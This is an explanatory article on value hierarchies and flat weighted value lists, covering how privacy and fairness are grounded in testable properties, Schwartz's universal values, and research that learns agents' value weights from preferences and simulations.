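# Value hierarchies: representing what agents care about from abstract values to testable properties

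## What a value hierarchy is

A value hierarchy places general values, such as fairness or privacy, above more specific items. The lower items may be narrower readings of a value, rules that follow from it, or conditions that a program can check. Psychologists use value hierarchies to describe what people care about. Engineers use them to turn a word like "sustainability" into design requirements, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe simulated agents, language models and communities that live under rules. The alternative is a flat list of weighted or ranked values, in which no value is more general than another.

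### Values, preferences, goals and norms

A letter for Ana's flatmate lies open on the kitchen table. Ana cares about privacy, both her own and other people's, so privacy is one of her values. Her preference, an ordering of two options, is to turn the letter face down rather than read it. Her goal is to have the letter back in her flatmate's room before guests arrive. The flat's rule against reading anyone else's post is a norm.

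The psychologist Kurt Lewin distinguished goals, which people can reach, from values, which are ideals that nobody fully realises. As Steinert (2023) recounts in *Psychology and Value*, values shape how a person reads a situation and which concrete goals she then forms. Ana will reach her goal in a minute or two, but she will never finish pursuing privacy. A preference covers only the options compared and may have little behind it, as with preferring tea to coffee. A norm belongs to a group and binds even the flatmate who does not care about privacy. According to Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, while values apply across them. Ana's value will matter again when a colleague leaves a laptop unlocked, though the house rule about post will not apply there.

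Writers define "value" in different ways. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, compared ten definitions and found values described as conceptions, beliefs, principles and convictions. They found broad agreement on two points: values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable or important, and groups as well as individuals can hold them. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference". Van de Poel, in *Design for values*, is stricter and counts something as a value only if it corresponds to a reason for a positive response. For example, the fact that a car is safe is such a reason, but the fact that it is red probably isn't.

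To build a value hierarchy, it is enough to define a value as something that a person, group or agent treats as important and uses to judge actions and outcomes, whether or not they are right to do so.

### Privacy on three levels

Van Zeeland (2025) observes in *Framing Privacy* that legislation around the world protects privacy as a human right, yet the word means different things to different people. An engineer told only to "respect privacy" does not know what to build. Troncoso (2021) writes in *Privacy & Online Rights* that the standard legal and philosophical definitions help explain what privacy is for, but are often too abstract for a designer who has to choose a technology.

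Two readings of "privacy" have led to two bodies of engineering work. Under the confidentiality reading, any exposure of information is itself a loss of privacy, so a good system exposes as little as possible. The control reading assumes that people will have to disclose some information anyway. *Can You Engineer Privacy?*, in Communications of the ACM, traces this second reading to Westin, who defined privacy as the claim of people and groups to decide when, how and how much others learn about them.

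Each reading supports conditions that a program can check. For confidentiality, one candidate is end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the key, so the network's routers and the messaging company's servers cannot read the messages. For control, one candidate is consent. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a literature review, treats consent, retention and erasure as part of turning data-protection principles into requirements and evidence.

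| Value | Narrower reading | Condition a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Confidentiality | No device except the sender's and the receiver's holds a key that decrypts the message |
| Privacy | Control over one's data | Every stored record about a person carries that person's consent to its current use |

The middle column lists intermediate value concepts, which sit between a broad value and its testable properties. The right-hand column lists those properties, which are conditions whose satisfaction a program can compute from the state or history of a system. Together, the properties form the grounding of "privacy", which is what the label means in one domain. When nobody has a formula, a grounding can also consist of judgements about which outcomes serve the value better.

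How privacy is interpreted can change which services respect it. Suppose one messaging service encrypts every message end to end but copies its users' address books without asking. A second service reads every message to filter spam, with the recorded consent of everyone involved. The first passes the confidentiality test and fails the consent test, and the second does the reverse. The interpretation can also affect whether values conflict. In van de Poel's example, privacy may conflict with explaining to people why an algorithm reached a decision about them if privacy means collecting no personal information at all, but it need not if privacy means informed consent.

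Neither property fully captures its reading. Encryption can hide what a message contains but still reveal who writes to whom and how often, and Troncoso holds that confidentiality should protect that information too. The guarantee also depends on authentication, because the key may be on exactly two devices, one of which belongs to an impostor. Van de Poel uses the term "adequacy" for the general question of whether a system that meets the requirements actually respects the value.

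The middle column is also incomplete. Troncoso adds a third reading, transparency, in which people can see what data they have exposed and who has used it. Communications of the ACM instead adds privacy as practice, the way people negotiate social boundaries, for instance by telling friends in a chat that they want to be left alone. The column also shows that one phrase can belong under two readings and need a different test for each. "Data minimisation" in the confidentiality tradition aims to let people use a service anonymously, whereas in the control tradition it only requires an organisation to collect no more data than its stated purpose needs.

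### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

The privacy example orders its items by generality. Much of the literature uses "hierarchy of values" to mean something else, and the senses are easy to confuse because some authors use more than one at once.

In psychology, a value hierarchy usually means a ranking of values by priority. Milton Rokeach proposed in 1973 that everyone has the same 36 values. Eighteen are terminal values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect and pleasure, and eighteen are instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. His survey asks people to rank each set by importance as guiding principles in their lives. People rank them differently, and Rokeach thought the order makes them who they are. Hollen, whose thesis follows Rokeach, defines a value system as a hierarchical organisation and explains that this means a rank ordering.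 Schwartz also uses "hierarchical" for the order of importance, although his theory separately sorts specific values under ten basic ones.

A ranking of this kind is a flat list in the terms used above, since honesty in first place is no more general than courage in fifth. It also does not specify what the labels mean. Steinert reports the psychologist Gregory Maio's point that two people may both endorse loyalty but interpret it differently. They could both rank it third and act in opposite ways. Maio therefore distinguishes systems of abstract values, single abstract values, and concrete instances of them.

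A taxonomy orders values by generality. Confidentiality is below privacy because it is a narrower concept, just as "oak" is narrower than "tree". The link between them doesn't show how much anyone cares about either value. If every item has exactly one parent, the structure is a value tree. Osman and d'Inverno allow several parents and define their taxonomy as a graph.

In a chain of means and ends, the lower item serves the higher one. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

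V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the intrinsic value of *o*, its value for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, on the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam puts the flu at −100 and its absence at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so vaccination is worth 6 to her even if she attaches no intrinsic value to it. If she came to believe that she was immune, its value would drop to zero.

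That sensitivity to belief separates the chain from the taxonomy. Miriam values vaccination as a means to health and could be wrong about whether it protects her, whereas confidentiality would remain a reading of privacy whatever we learned about causes. Rokeach also described instrumental values as means to terminal ones, but his survey only collects two rankings, which cannot show which conduct a respondent thinks will serve which end. De Font-Reaulx makes the corresponding objection to utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes in line with a person's preferences. Such a function can record how much Miriam values vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values vaccination because she thinks it prevents flu.

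Finally, some authors group values into levels by who holds them. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes a macro level of universal ethics, a meso level of national, cultural and industry values, and a micro level of values within organisations and particular tasks. Psychologists similarly separate personal from cultural values. The same value can appear at every level. For example, a country protects privacy by law, a hospital has a policy on patient records, and a nurse cares about privacy whatever the policy requires. Values at a higher level are also a poor guide to what the people within it value. Steinert cites research suggesting that values vary more between individuals in the same society than between societies.

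### Narrow items with high priority

An item's generality does not determine its priority. Someone may care a great deal that nobody uses her medical records without asking, but care fairly little about other aspects of privacy. A taxonomy would put this consent requirement at the bottom because it is so specific, but she would rank it near the top.

Osman and d'Inverno propose a way of assigning importance (the number or rank that represents how much a value matters to its holder) that gives no extra importance to values at the top of the taxonomy. Under their rule, a parent's importance is the average of its children's. If control has an importance of 0.8 and confidentiality 0.2, their parent, privacy, has 0.5. The consent test is the only item under control, so it also has 0.8 and outranks privacy. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so under this rule no parent can outrank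 its most important child.

### What the upper levels might add

Once the concrete items have weights, the levels above them aren't needed to calculate an alignment score, which measures how far behaviour satisfies a set of values given their importance. Each of the two messaging services can be scored by adding up the weights of the tests it passes. The service with encryption and no consent gets 0.2, and the service with consent and no encryption gets 0.8. If we deleted the words "privacy", "confidentiality" and "control" but kept the two tests and their weights, both scores and the choice between the services would stay the same.

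Osman and d'Inverno anticipate the objection that a machine needs only the testable properties, and reply that people need the upper levels of the hierarchy. When a new community takes over a system and finds that the old tests do not express what it means by a value, the upper levels give its members something to deliberate about. For example, a clinic that adopted the spam-filtering service could keep privacy as a value, decide that its patients mean confidentiality by it, and ask for a different test. With only the tests and weights, the clinic would have no record of what either test was for. This seems right, though a sceptic could answer that a comment beside each test would also record its purpose.

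De Font-Reaulx claims a larger benefit, which is that structure lets an observer infer a person's unknown values from known ones. This matters because people never reveal their attitudes to most possible outcomes. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. But the inference depends on beliefs about causes and effects, so it supports chains of means and ends. Extending it to taxonomies takes a further argument, since an observer who knows that Ana values privacy still can't tell whether she cares more about secrecy or consent.

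The main positions differ over where the levels come from and what they are for. The flat-list approach only weights or orders values, and *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) describes this as the usual treatment in work on values and AI. A second approach starts from a set of values that all people supposedly share, such as Schwartz's ten, and builds a tree of specific items beneath each. Van de Poel puts norms between values and design requirements so that a designer can ask whether meeting a requirement serves the value above it. Osman and d'Inverno let each community adapt a general taxonomy by changing the importance of its items and adding new ones. Researchers who study language models can build a taxonomy from the values a model expresses. *Values in the Wild* (2025) does this by sorting 3,307 values from real conversations with the AI assistant Claude into four levels.

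## Flat lists of values with weights

A flat list is simple to specify. If a traveller cares about speed, cost and comfort, three weights that add up to 1 describe her priorities, and an observer has to estimate only two of them because the third follows. A tree over the same values would also need links between its levels, which somebody has to choose and justify. The extra levels may not change any choices. If they combine by fixed weighted averages, the tree ranks options exactly as a flat list of its lowest items would with suitable weights.

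A short list also suits the evidence that people provide. A choice between two options gives at most one yes-or-no answer about someone's priorities, and researchers rarely see more than a handful of choices per person. That may be enough to estimate two numbers. When two people have weights over the same values, researchers can compare the weights directly or count the decisions on which the two would choose differently. If the values are arranged in trees of different shapes, someone must first decide which items correspond before the two people can be compared on a common scale.

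### The weighted-sum model

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, start from a set of value labels, v₁ to vₘ. Their grounding ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best for each value, with ties allowed. The researchers assume that a number can represent each position in the ranking, so that Aᵢ(e) is higher the better outcome *e* serves value *i*. An agent's value system then combines these rankings into one overall ranking of the same outcomes. The combination could take many forms, but they restrict it to a weighted sum:

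A(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They are the only part of the formula that differs between agents who share a grounding.

Suppose two people are choosing between an express train and a regional one. One is on a business trip and puts weights of 0.7 on speed, 0.1 on cost and 0.2 on comfort. The other is going shopping and puts 0.1 on speed, 0.8 on cost and 0.1 on comfort.

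| | Speed | Cost | Comfort | Business traveller's total | Shopper's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Regional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The business traveller takes the express and the shopper takes the regional train, although they agree on how fast, cheap and comfortable each train is. Comfort doesn't affect either decision because the trains are equally comfortable.

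The formula needs more than each value's ranking of the outcomes, though. In an example from the same paper, one value ranks three outcomes *a*, *c*, *b* from best to worst, and a second value ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The agent's overall order is *a*, *b*, *c*. If the scores on the two values are (1, 0) for *a*, (0, 1) for *b* and (0.3, 0.3) for *c*, then weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the agent's order. If the second score of *c* is 0.7 instead, each value still ranks the outcomes the same way. But the scores of *c* are now 30% of *a*'s plus 70% of *b*'s, so its total always lies between theirs and no weights can put it last. A learner that fixes the scores before the weights may therefore find that no weights fit, which is why the researchers estimate the grounding and the weights together.

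### Learning weights from train journeys

Their data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that people chose based on time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, and they defined these values themselves. A shorter trip was better for time efficiency and a cheaper one for cost efficiency. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where it had only one of the two, they left that comparison to the model.

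They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into predicted choices. In this model, the probability of preferring *e* to *e′* is exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)). A gap of 0.3, like the business traveller's above, gives a probability of about 57%, and wider gaps bring it closer to 100%. The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to whichever of several value systems best fits her choices and adjusting each system to fit the people assigned to it. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions.

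With a single value system for everyone, the method reproduced 80.7% of each person's choices on average and put nearly all the weight on comfort. With three value systems, it reproduced 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, had a weight of 0.92 on comfort. The second group, about 88 people, had 0.70 on time and 0.26 on comfort, and the third, about 38 people, had 0.89 on cost. Business trips made up 23% of the second group's journeys, compared with 9% overall, and shopping trips made up 16% of the third group's, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had not used trip purpose, so this is some evidence that the weights reflect real differences between people, though the shopping result is based on only about six people.

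Testing the flat list against other methods shows how much accuracy it loses. The last column gives the share of single-value comparisons, such as which route is cheaper, that each method got right.

| Method | Choices reproduced | Value comparisons reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model with no values in it | 96.4% | About 50% or less |
| One value system, definitions weakly enforced | 89.5% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
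| Three value systems | 84.5% | 100% |
| One value system | 80.7% | 100% |
| One value system, grounding learned before weights | 75.0% | 100% |

The model with no values did best by a wide margin. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's choices are too complex for a linear weighting of simple values to explain fully, and defend their method as a balance between accuracy and explanation. The gap may partly reflect overfitting, since they report how well each method fits the recorded choices, not how well it predicts new ones. The result doesn't support hierarchies, because the best model has no levels either.

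### Learning weights from sequences of actions

Choosing a train is a single decision, but in reinforcement learning an agent takes many actions in a row. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted sum to this setting by giving every action a separate reward for each value. An agent's weights combine those rewards into one number per action, and the agent learns a policy to maximise the total.

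They tested the method on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters who share five sets of weights balance professionalism, which means following best practice, against proximity, which means saving lives above all else. In the second, 28 drivers who share 14 sets of weights cross a road grid while trading off reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and a smooth ride. As it learns, the algorithm has the agents compare pairs of action sequences, both on each value and overall. The researchers compared the algorithm with their 2025 method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that also collects comparisons during learning but does not sort agents into groups.

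On comparisons held back for testing, the new method reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences, against 92.2% for PbMORL and 91.5% for the 2025 method. For the drivers, the figures were 90.8%, 89.0% and 77.1%. The new method also recovered the meanings of the values better, although it got only 74.8% of the comfort comparisons right.

The policies differed far more than these percentages did. A set of policies can be judged by how much worse it is than the best available policies, under the weighting of the values where that gap is largest. For the firefighters, this loss was 0.17 for the new method, 1.24 for PbMORL and 46.7 for the 2025 method, whose policies the researchers call incompetent. A value system can match more than nine in ten of an agent's stated preferences and still lead to poor policies, because the comparisons used to learn it may not cover the situations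 its policy leads to.

The new method still grouped agents imprecisely, usually finding four groups of firefighters where there were five sets of weights, and between four and six groups of drivers where there were 14. A more basic limit is that the researchers built every simulated agent with a shared grounding and a weighted sum. The results show that an algorithm can recover such weights when they exist, but are not evidence that people have them.

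Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate individual agents' weights. They use both comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would make observed behaviour optimal. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so choosing one requires further assumptions. They simulate two tasks. In the firefighter scenario, the meanings of the values are especially hard to learn. In route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, the weights are harder to learn because the values are correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choice of it tells us little about whether she cares about time or money.

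### Choosing plans and settling arguments

Other researchers write the list by hand and use it to guide an agent's actions. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield et al., 2017) does this for BDI agents, which are programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. These agents often have several plans for one goal. According to *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), the 2017 paper represents plans in a tree that runs from goals down to actions, and annotates the actions with their effects on values. The agent can then use those effects to choose a plan.

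For example, suppose the goal is dinner. Ordering pizza scores +2 for pleasure and −1 for health, and making soup scores +1 for each. Under a weighted sum, an agent with weights of 0.8 on pleasure and 0.2 on health prefers pizza, by 1.4 to 1.0. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it prefers soup, by 1.0 to 0.2. The tree in this design orders goals and actions, but the values have no levels, so a value hierarchy would have to be added separately.

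Value-based argumentation, developed by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, needs only a ranking of values. It builds on a simpler framework of arguments and the attacks between them. Bench-Capon adds the value that each argument promotes and gives each audience its own ranking of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

One argument in the case of Ana's letter is that she should open it because it may contain an urgent test result, and this promotes health. The opposing argument is that she should leave it closed because it is addressed to her flatmate, and this promotes privacy. The two arguments attack each other. For an audience that puts health first, the privacy argument's attack fails and the health argument stands, while an audience that puts privacy first reaches the opposite verdict. A third argument is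 that opening the letter would not protect anyone's health, because the clinic phones with urgent results. It attacks the first argument and promotes the same value, health, so the attack succeeds with both audiences and both conclude that Ana should leave the letter closed.

The framework thus separates disputes that depend on the order of values from disputes that do not. But a ranking doesn't represent how much of each value is at stake. An audience that ranks health first will put a trivial health benefit ahead of preventing a grave breach of privacy, unless someone supplies another argument. With weights, a large enough loss of privacy could outweigh the health benefit.

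### Wealth and fairness in the ultimatum game

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, asked whether agents that act on a list of values behave like people. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, yet people sometimes turn down offers of as much as 40% of the total.

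The researchers adopt Schwartz's ten basic values, but their agents use only two of the more specific values beneath them, wealth and fairness. With 1,000 units at stake, satisfaction of wealth rises steadily with the amount an agent receives, while satisfaction of fairness peaks at an equal split and falls to zero when one player gets everything. Each value has some importance to each agent, and the more an agent cares about one, the less it cares about the other.

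The researchers compared three ways of combining the satisfaction of wealth with that of fairness. One of them, a weighted sum, did badly because no agent using it prefers a demand between 500 and 1,000. Above an equal split, each extra unit demanded adds 0.001 to the satisfaction of wealth and takes 0.002 from that of fairness. The agent therefore demands all 1,000 if wealth is more than twice as important to it as fairness, and 500 otherwise. The people in the data demanded 562 on average, with a standard deviation of 129.

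Mercuur and colleagues therefore chose a formula that divides each importance by the satisfaction of its value and treats the results as penalties:

u = −i_w / (s_w + ds) − i_f / (s_f + ds)

Here i is importance, s is satisfaction, the subscripts stand for wealth and fairness, and ds is a constant. Each value's penalty grows steeply as its satisfaction approaches zero, so agents compromise. If ds is negligible, an agent that gives both values equal importance demands about 586. The list is still flat under this formula, but a gain on one value no longer always makes up for a loss on the other at the same rate.

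The human data consisted of 5,950 demands and replies from five earlier studies. For the first round, the researchers compared value-based agents with an agent that learns which demands bring in the most money and with a norm-following agent, which does what it thinks the other player expects.

| First round | Average demand | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 81% |
| Value-based agents | 561 | 82% |
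| Money-maximising learners | 551 | 60% |
| Norm-following agents | 494 | 50% |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers adjusted two numbers, the mean and spread of the agents' priorities, to bring these same two averages as close as possible to the human ones. A good fit was still not guaranteed, since no setting of the learning model, one of the rivals, came close on both averages. An independent survey of how much players care about wealth and fairness would be a stronger test, and the researchers suggest collecting such data.

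Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, and their acceptance rate fell and then recovered. Agents with fixed values cannot reproduce any of these changes. Adding norm-following agents, for instance ten among 32 players, put most of the simulated averages within the range of the human data, but no mixture reproduced the recovery in acceptance.

### Changing the weights with the context

People's priorities shift with their circumstances, and a flat list can represent this by storing a different set of weights for each context. Tzeng and colleagues do this in Exanna, a framework for agents that explain their conduct to each other. In their example, an agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and reverses the two in normal times. Before it acts, the agent identifies its context, looks up the matching weights and computes its payoffs from them.

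The payoffs from their simulation, in which agents decide whether to wear a mask, illustrate the effect. Where the risk of infection is high, wearing a mask scores +1 for health and going without scores −1. For an agent that dislikes masks, wearing one scores −1 for freedom and going without scores +1. With weights of 0.7 on health and 0.3 on freedom, wearing a mask totals 0.4 and going without totals −0.4. Swapping the weights swaps the totals. (The full payoff also includes the location and other agents' reactions.) Context can also enter through the grounding, with the weights unchanged. For example, wearing a mask scores 0 for health where there is no risk of infection.

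The simulation covered only a pandemic, so it did not test the switching of weights. Half of its 200 agents cared only about health and the other half only about freedom. The simulation compared ways for agents to justify their decisions. Exanna agents shared private information only if it was relevant to their own values or the other party's. Agents in one comparison group shared everything, and those in the other shared the full rules behind their decisions. Other agents accepted 60% of the Exanna justifications and 58% of those from each comparison group. Exanna agents also withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none. The design shows that a flat list can represent priorities that depend on context, and the experiment shows that values can help an agent decide what to disclose.

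Using separate weights for each context also means there are more weights to set or learn. If the weights in each context sum to one, three values in ten contexts require 20 free weights instead of two. An observer who learns someone's priorities at work also can't infer her priorities at home without a rule connecting the two.

### When a label means different things

The main objection to flat lists is that two agents who give a value the same weight may care about different things. In the ultimatum-game model, fairness means an equal split. Suppose a proposer instead believes that fairness lets whoever earned the money keep 700 of the 1,000, and she demands 700. An observer who assumes fairness means an equal split will conclude that she cares little about it, when she may care a great deal. The observer cannot tell which is true from her demand alone. The observer also cannot safely compare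 her weight on fairness with anyone else's, and the ability to make such comparisons is one of the main attractions of flat lists.

Something similar may have happened in the Swiss study. Comfort was the only value whose definition left some cases open, and it received almost all the weight when one value system had to fit everyone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the model may have exploited that freedom. If so, part of comfort's weight reflects choices that the other two values didn't explain, rather than a concern for comfort. The run with weakly enforced definitions is consistent with this explanation, since it fitted more choices by letting "time efficiency" diverge from travel time.

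They answer the objection by learning what a value label means separately from the weights. A researcher asks each person which of two outcomes is fairer and which they would choose. The fairness judgments are used to learn a single grounding for the whole group, and the choices are used to learn the weights. Coherence is the average share of people's value comparisons that the common grounding reproduces. It indicates whether people agree closely enough on the label's meaning for their weights to be comparable.

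This is a good answer in principle, and it turns a philosophical worry into something researchers can measure, but nobody has yet tested it rigorously in these studies. Coherence was perfect for the train journeys, but the researchers had generated the value comparisons from their own definitions, without asking the travellers what comfort meant to them. In the 2026 simulations, they gave all the agents the same grounding. They expect near-agreement in some fields, such as medicine, and accept that it may fail in multicultural societies.

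Where a single "fairness" label fails to capture a disagreement, a modeller could split it into "fairness as equal shares" and "fairness as reward for effort", each with its own weight. The list would stay flat and describe the disagreement correctly, but it would not record that both entries are interpretations of fairness.

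## Universal values with value trees beneath them

Unlike the flat list, a value tree can show that the two readings of fairness are related, because it places both under one parent. Researchers who simulate societies often take the values at the top of the tree from Schwartz, who holds that everyone shares the same few broad values. On this view, people differ in how much each value matters to them and in what they think it requires in practice.

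Placing everyone's value trees under the same universal values makes people easier to compare. Suppose one villager shows her concern for others by giving money away and another by caring for the elderly. A researcher can place both actions under the same value and compare how much it matters to each villager. The comparison assumes that everyone shares the top values and that the researcher has attached the right actions to them.

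### Ten values and the items below them

According to Schwartz, people in all cultures recognise ten values, each with its own motivating goal. He expects them to be universal because all people must meet biological needs, coordinate with others, and help their groups survive. For example, people who live together need to restrain some impulses that upset others, so conformity should be a value in every culture.

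*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the ten values into 19. The table lists both sets and the four higher-order groups Schwartz places above them.

| Higher-order group | Value | Goal | In the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | One value |
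| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | One value |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | One value |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
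| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

"Face" means protecting one's public image, and it lies between power and security. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence, because a person may give up her own interests either to meet social expectations or out of concern for others.

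The level below the values consists of survey items. The Schwartz Value Survey has 56 or 57 of them, and those for universalism include equality, social justice, a world at peace and unity with nature. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people by their goals and wishes, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. A respondent who says she resembles someone who cares about the environment gets a higher score for universalism.

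The theory therefore contains a hierarchy, from the four general groups through the values to the more specific items. But even the items are far from testable properties, because a program cannot compute either the value "universalism" or the item "social justice" from the state of a village.

The narrower values can still distinguish people whom the broad ones group together. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany. In all three countries, people who cared more about societal security were much more likely to expect immigration to have bad consequences, but caring about personal security did not predict this. A single security score would have hidden that these respondents were worried about social order rather than their own safety.

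### Why the values form a circle

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle according to how compatible they are when someone tries to act on two of them in a single decision. Defying an authority, for instance, can express both self-direction and stimulation, so those values are neighbours. The same act brings self-direction into conflict with conformity, which is on the other side of the circle. The second column of the table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal.

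A tree loses much of this information. Suppose we put the four groups under a common root and the ten values under the groups. The path from universalism to self-direction goes up through self-transcendence to the root and down through openness to change, and the path from universalism to power is just as long. On the circle, however, self-direction is next to universalism and power is opposite it. If we learn that someone puts universalism first, we can guess from the circle that she puts power low, but not from the tree.

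Hedonism causes a different problem, because it shares features of two groups and a tree allows each item only one parent. Adding a level above the four groups causes a similar problem, because the groups can reasonably be paired in two ways and a tree can keep only one. One way is to pair openness to change with self-transcendence, since both concern growth, and self-enhancement with conservation, since both mostly concern protection against threats. The other is to pair openness to change with self-enhancement, since both concern outcomes for oneself, and self-transcendence with conservation, since both mostly concern outcomes for other people and institutions.

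Schwartz and colleagues compare values to colours, which shade into one another without natural boundaries. They accept that the division into ten was arbitrary, and say that researchers may use 19, ten, four or even two values, depending on their purpose. If they are right, researchers who build value trees on the theory are choosing the number of trees themselves, even though the circular order of the values is a discovery about people.

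Schwartz and colleagues warn that neighbouring values on the circle may not be evenly spaced, so the values that look most opposed in the diagram are not necessarily the ones that conflict most.

### Evidence from different countries

Multidimensional scaling turns survey answers into a map on which closely associated items tend to lie near each other. Schwartz and colleagues looked for divisions within the ten values by inspecting the maps of 344 samples from 83 countries. Of these samples, 255 had answered the Schwartz Value Survey and 89 the portrait questionnaire. With both questionnaires, for example, universalism split into separate regions for tolerance, concern for society and protecting nature.

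Some parts of the circle were less stable. Universalism and benevolence swapped places in about half of the portrait samples. "Healthy", which the original survey counted as a personal security item, was far from the other security items in 45% of the 255 samples. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies considerably between cultures.

Since these maps had helped shape the list of 19 values, the researchers needed new data to test it. They wrote a questionnaire with three items for each value and gave it to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers vary together as a theory predicts, supported the distinctions between the 19 values. Maps made from the new data largely supported the predicted order of the values around the circle.

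This is good evidence that the structure recurs across several languages, but weaker evidence that it is universal. The new test covered ten countries (Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States), and almost two thirds of its participants were university students. The 83-country collection is much broader, but even there the researchers supplied the items, so respondents could not reveal a value that no item mentioned. A cluster of survey answers also does not establish that the grouping predicts how someone will judge a particular case, which needs a separate test.

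### Arguing about what a value means

Schwartz's theory does not specify which actions serve which values, and people may disagree about that even when they hold the same value. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2010) wanted to let software agents argue about this. Earlier systems, including extensions of Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation, took as given whether a change in the world promotes a value.

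*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the difficulty with the earlier approach. A designer has to list every possible change from one state to another and mark whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. With 20 states and five values, that takes 2,000 entries. If two agents have different entries for "fun", neither can explain why.

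Van der Weide and colleagues represent a value as an ordering of outcomes from worse to better. They break this ordering down into more concrete ones until each depends on a single attribute, such as price or floor area. Each link between levels provides a reason that another argument may defeat. For example, bigger houses tend to be more comfortable, so a house's greater size is a reason to think it more comfortable.

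In their example, an agent called Alpha owns a 60-square-metre house in a suburb. A 50-square-metre house downtown is for sale at $220,000, and a 100-square-metre house in a village is for sale at $190,000. Alpha wants low costs, fun and comfort, in that order of priority. To Alpha, fun means living near the centre, where friends are, and comfort means quiet and space.

Alpha can now argue for and against moving downtown. The downtown house is more central, so it is more fun, which is a reason to buy it. It is also in a noisier area, so it is less comfortable, which is a reason to stay. Since Alpha ranks fun above comfort, the argument from fun defeats the argument from comfort. But moving costs money and staying does not, and Alpha ranks costs above fun, so Alpha stays in the suburb.

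A second agent, Beta, also values fun but takes it to mean being close to nature. Once both agents have broken the value down, they can see that they disagree about the link between fun and a central location, and argue about that link.

The breakdown can also produce testable properties. Alpha is satisfied with the present floor area and can borrow at most $200,000. A program can therefore check new listings for houses that are downtown, have at least 60 square metres of floor area and cost no more than $200,000. The downtown house passes only the location test, while the village house passes the size and price tests.

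This structure is not strictly a tree, because Alpha judges both centrality and quiet from the neighbourhood, which puts that one attribute under both fun and comfort. Downtown is the best neighbourhood for fun and the worst for quiet. The method also has the weakness of ranked values noted earlier for Bench-Capon's framework. Van der Weide and colleagues point out that if costs rank above centrality, a suburban house that is $1 cheaper beats a house downtown. They suggest adding distances between attribute values to prevent this.

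### Choosing a job in a fishing village

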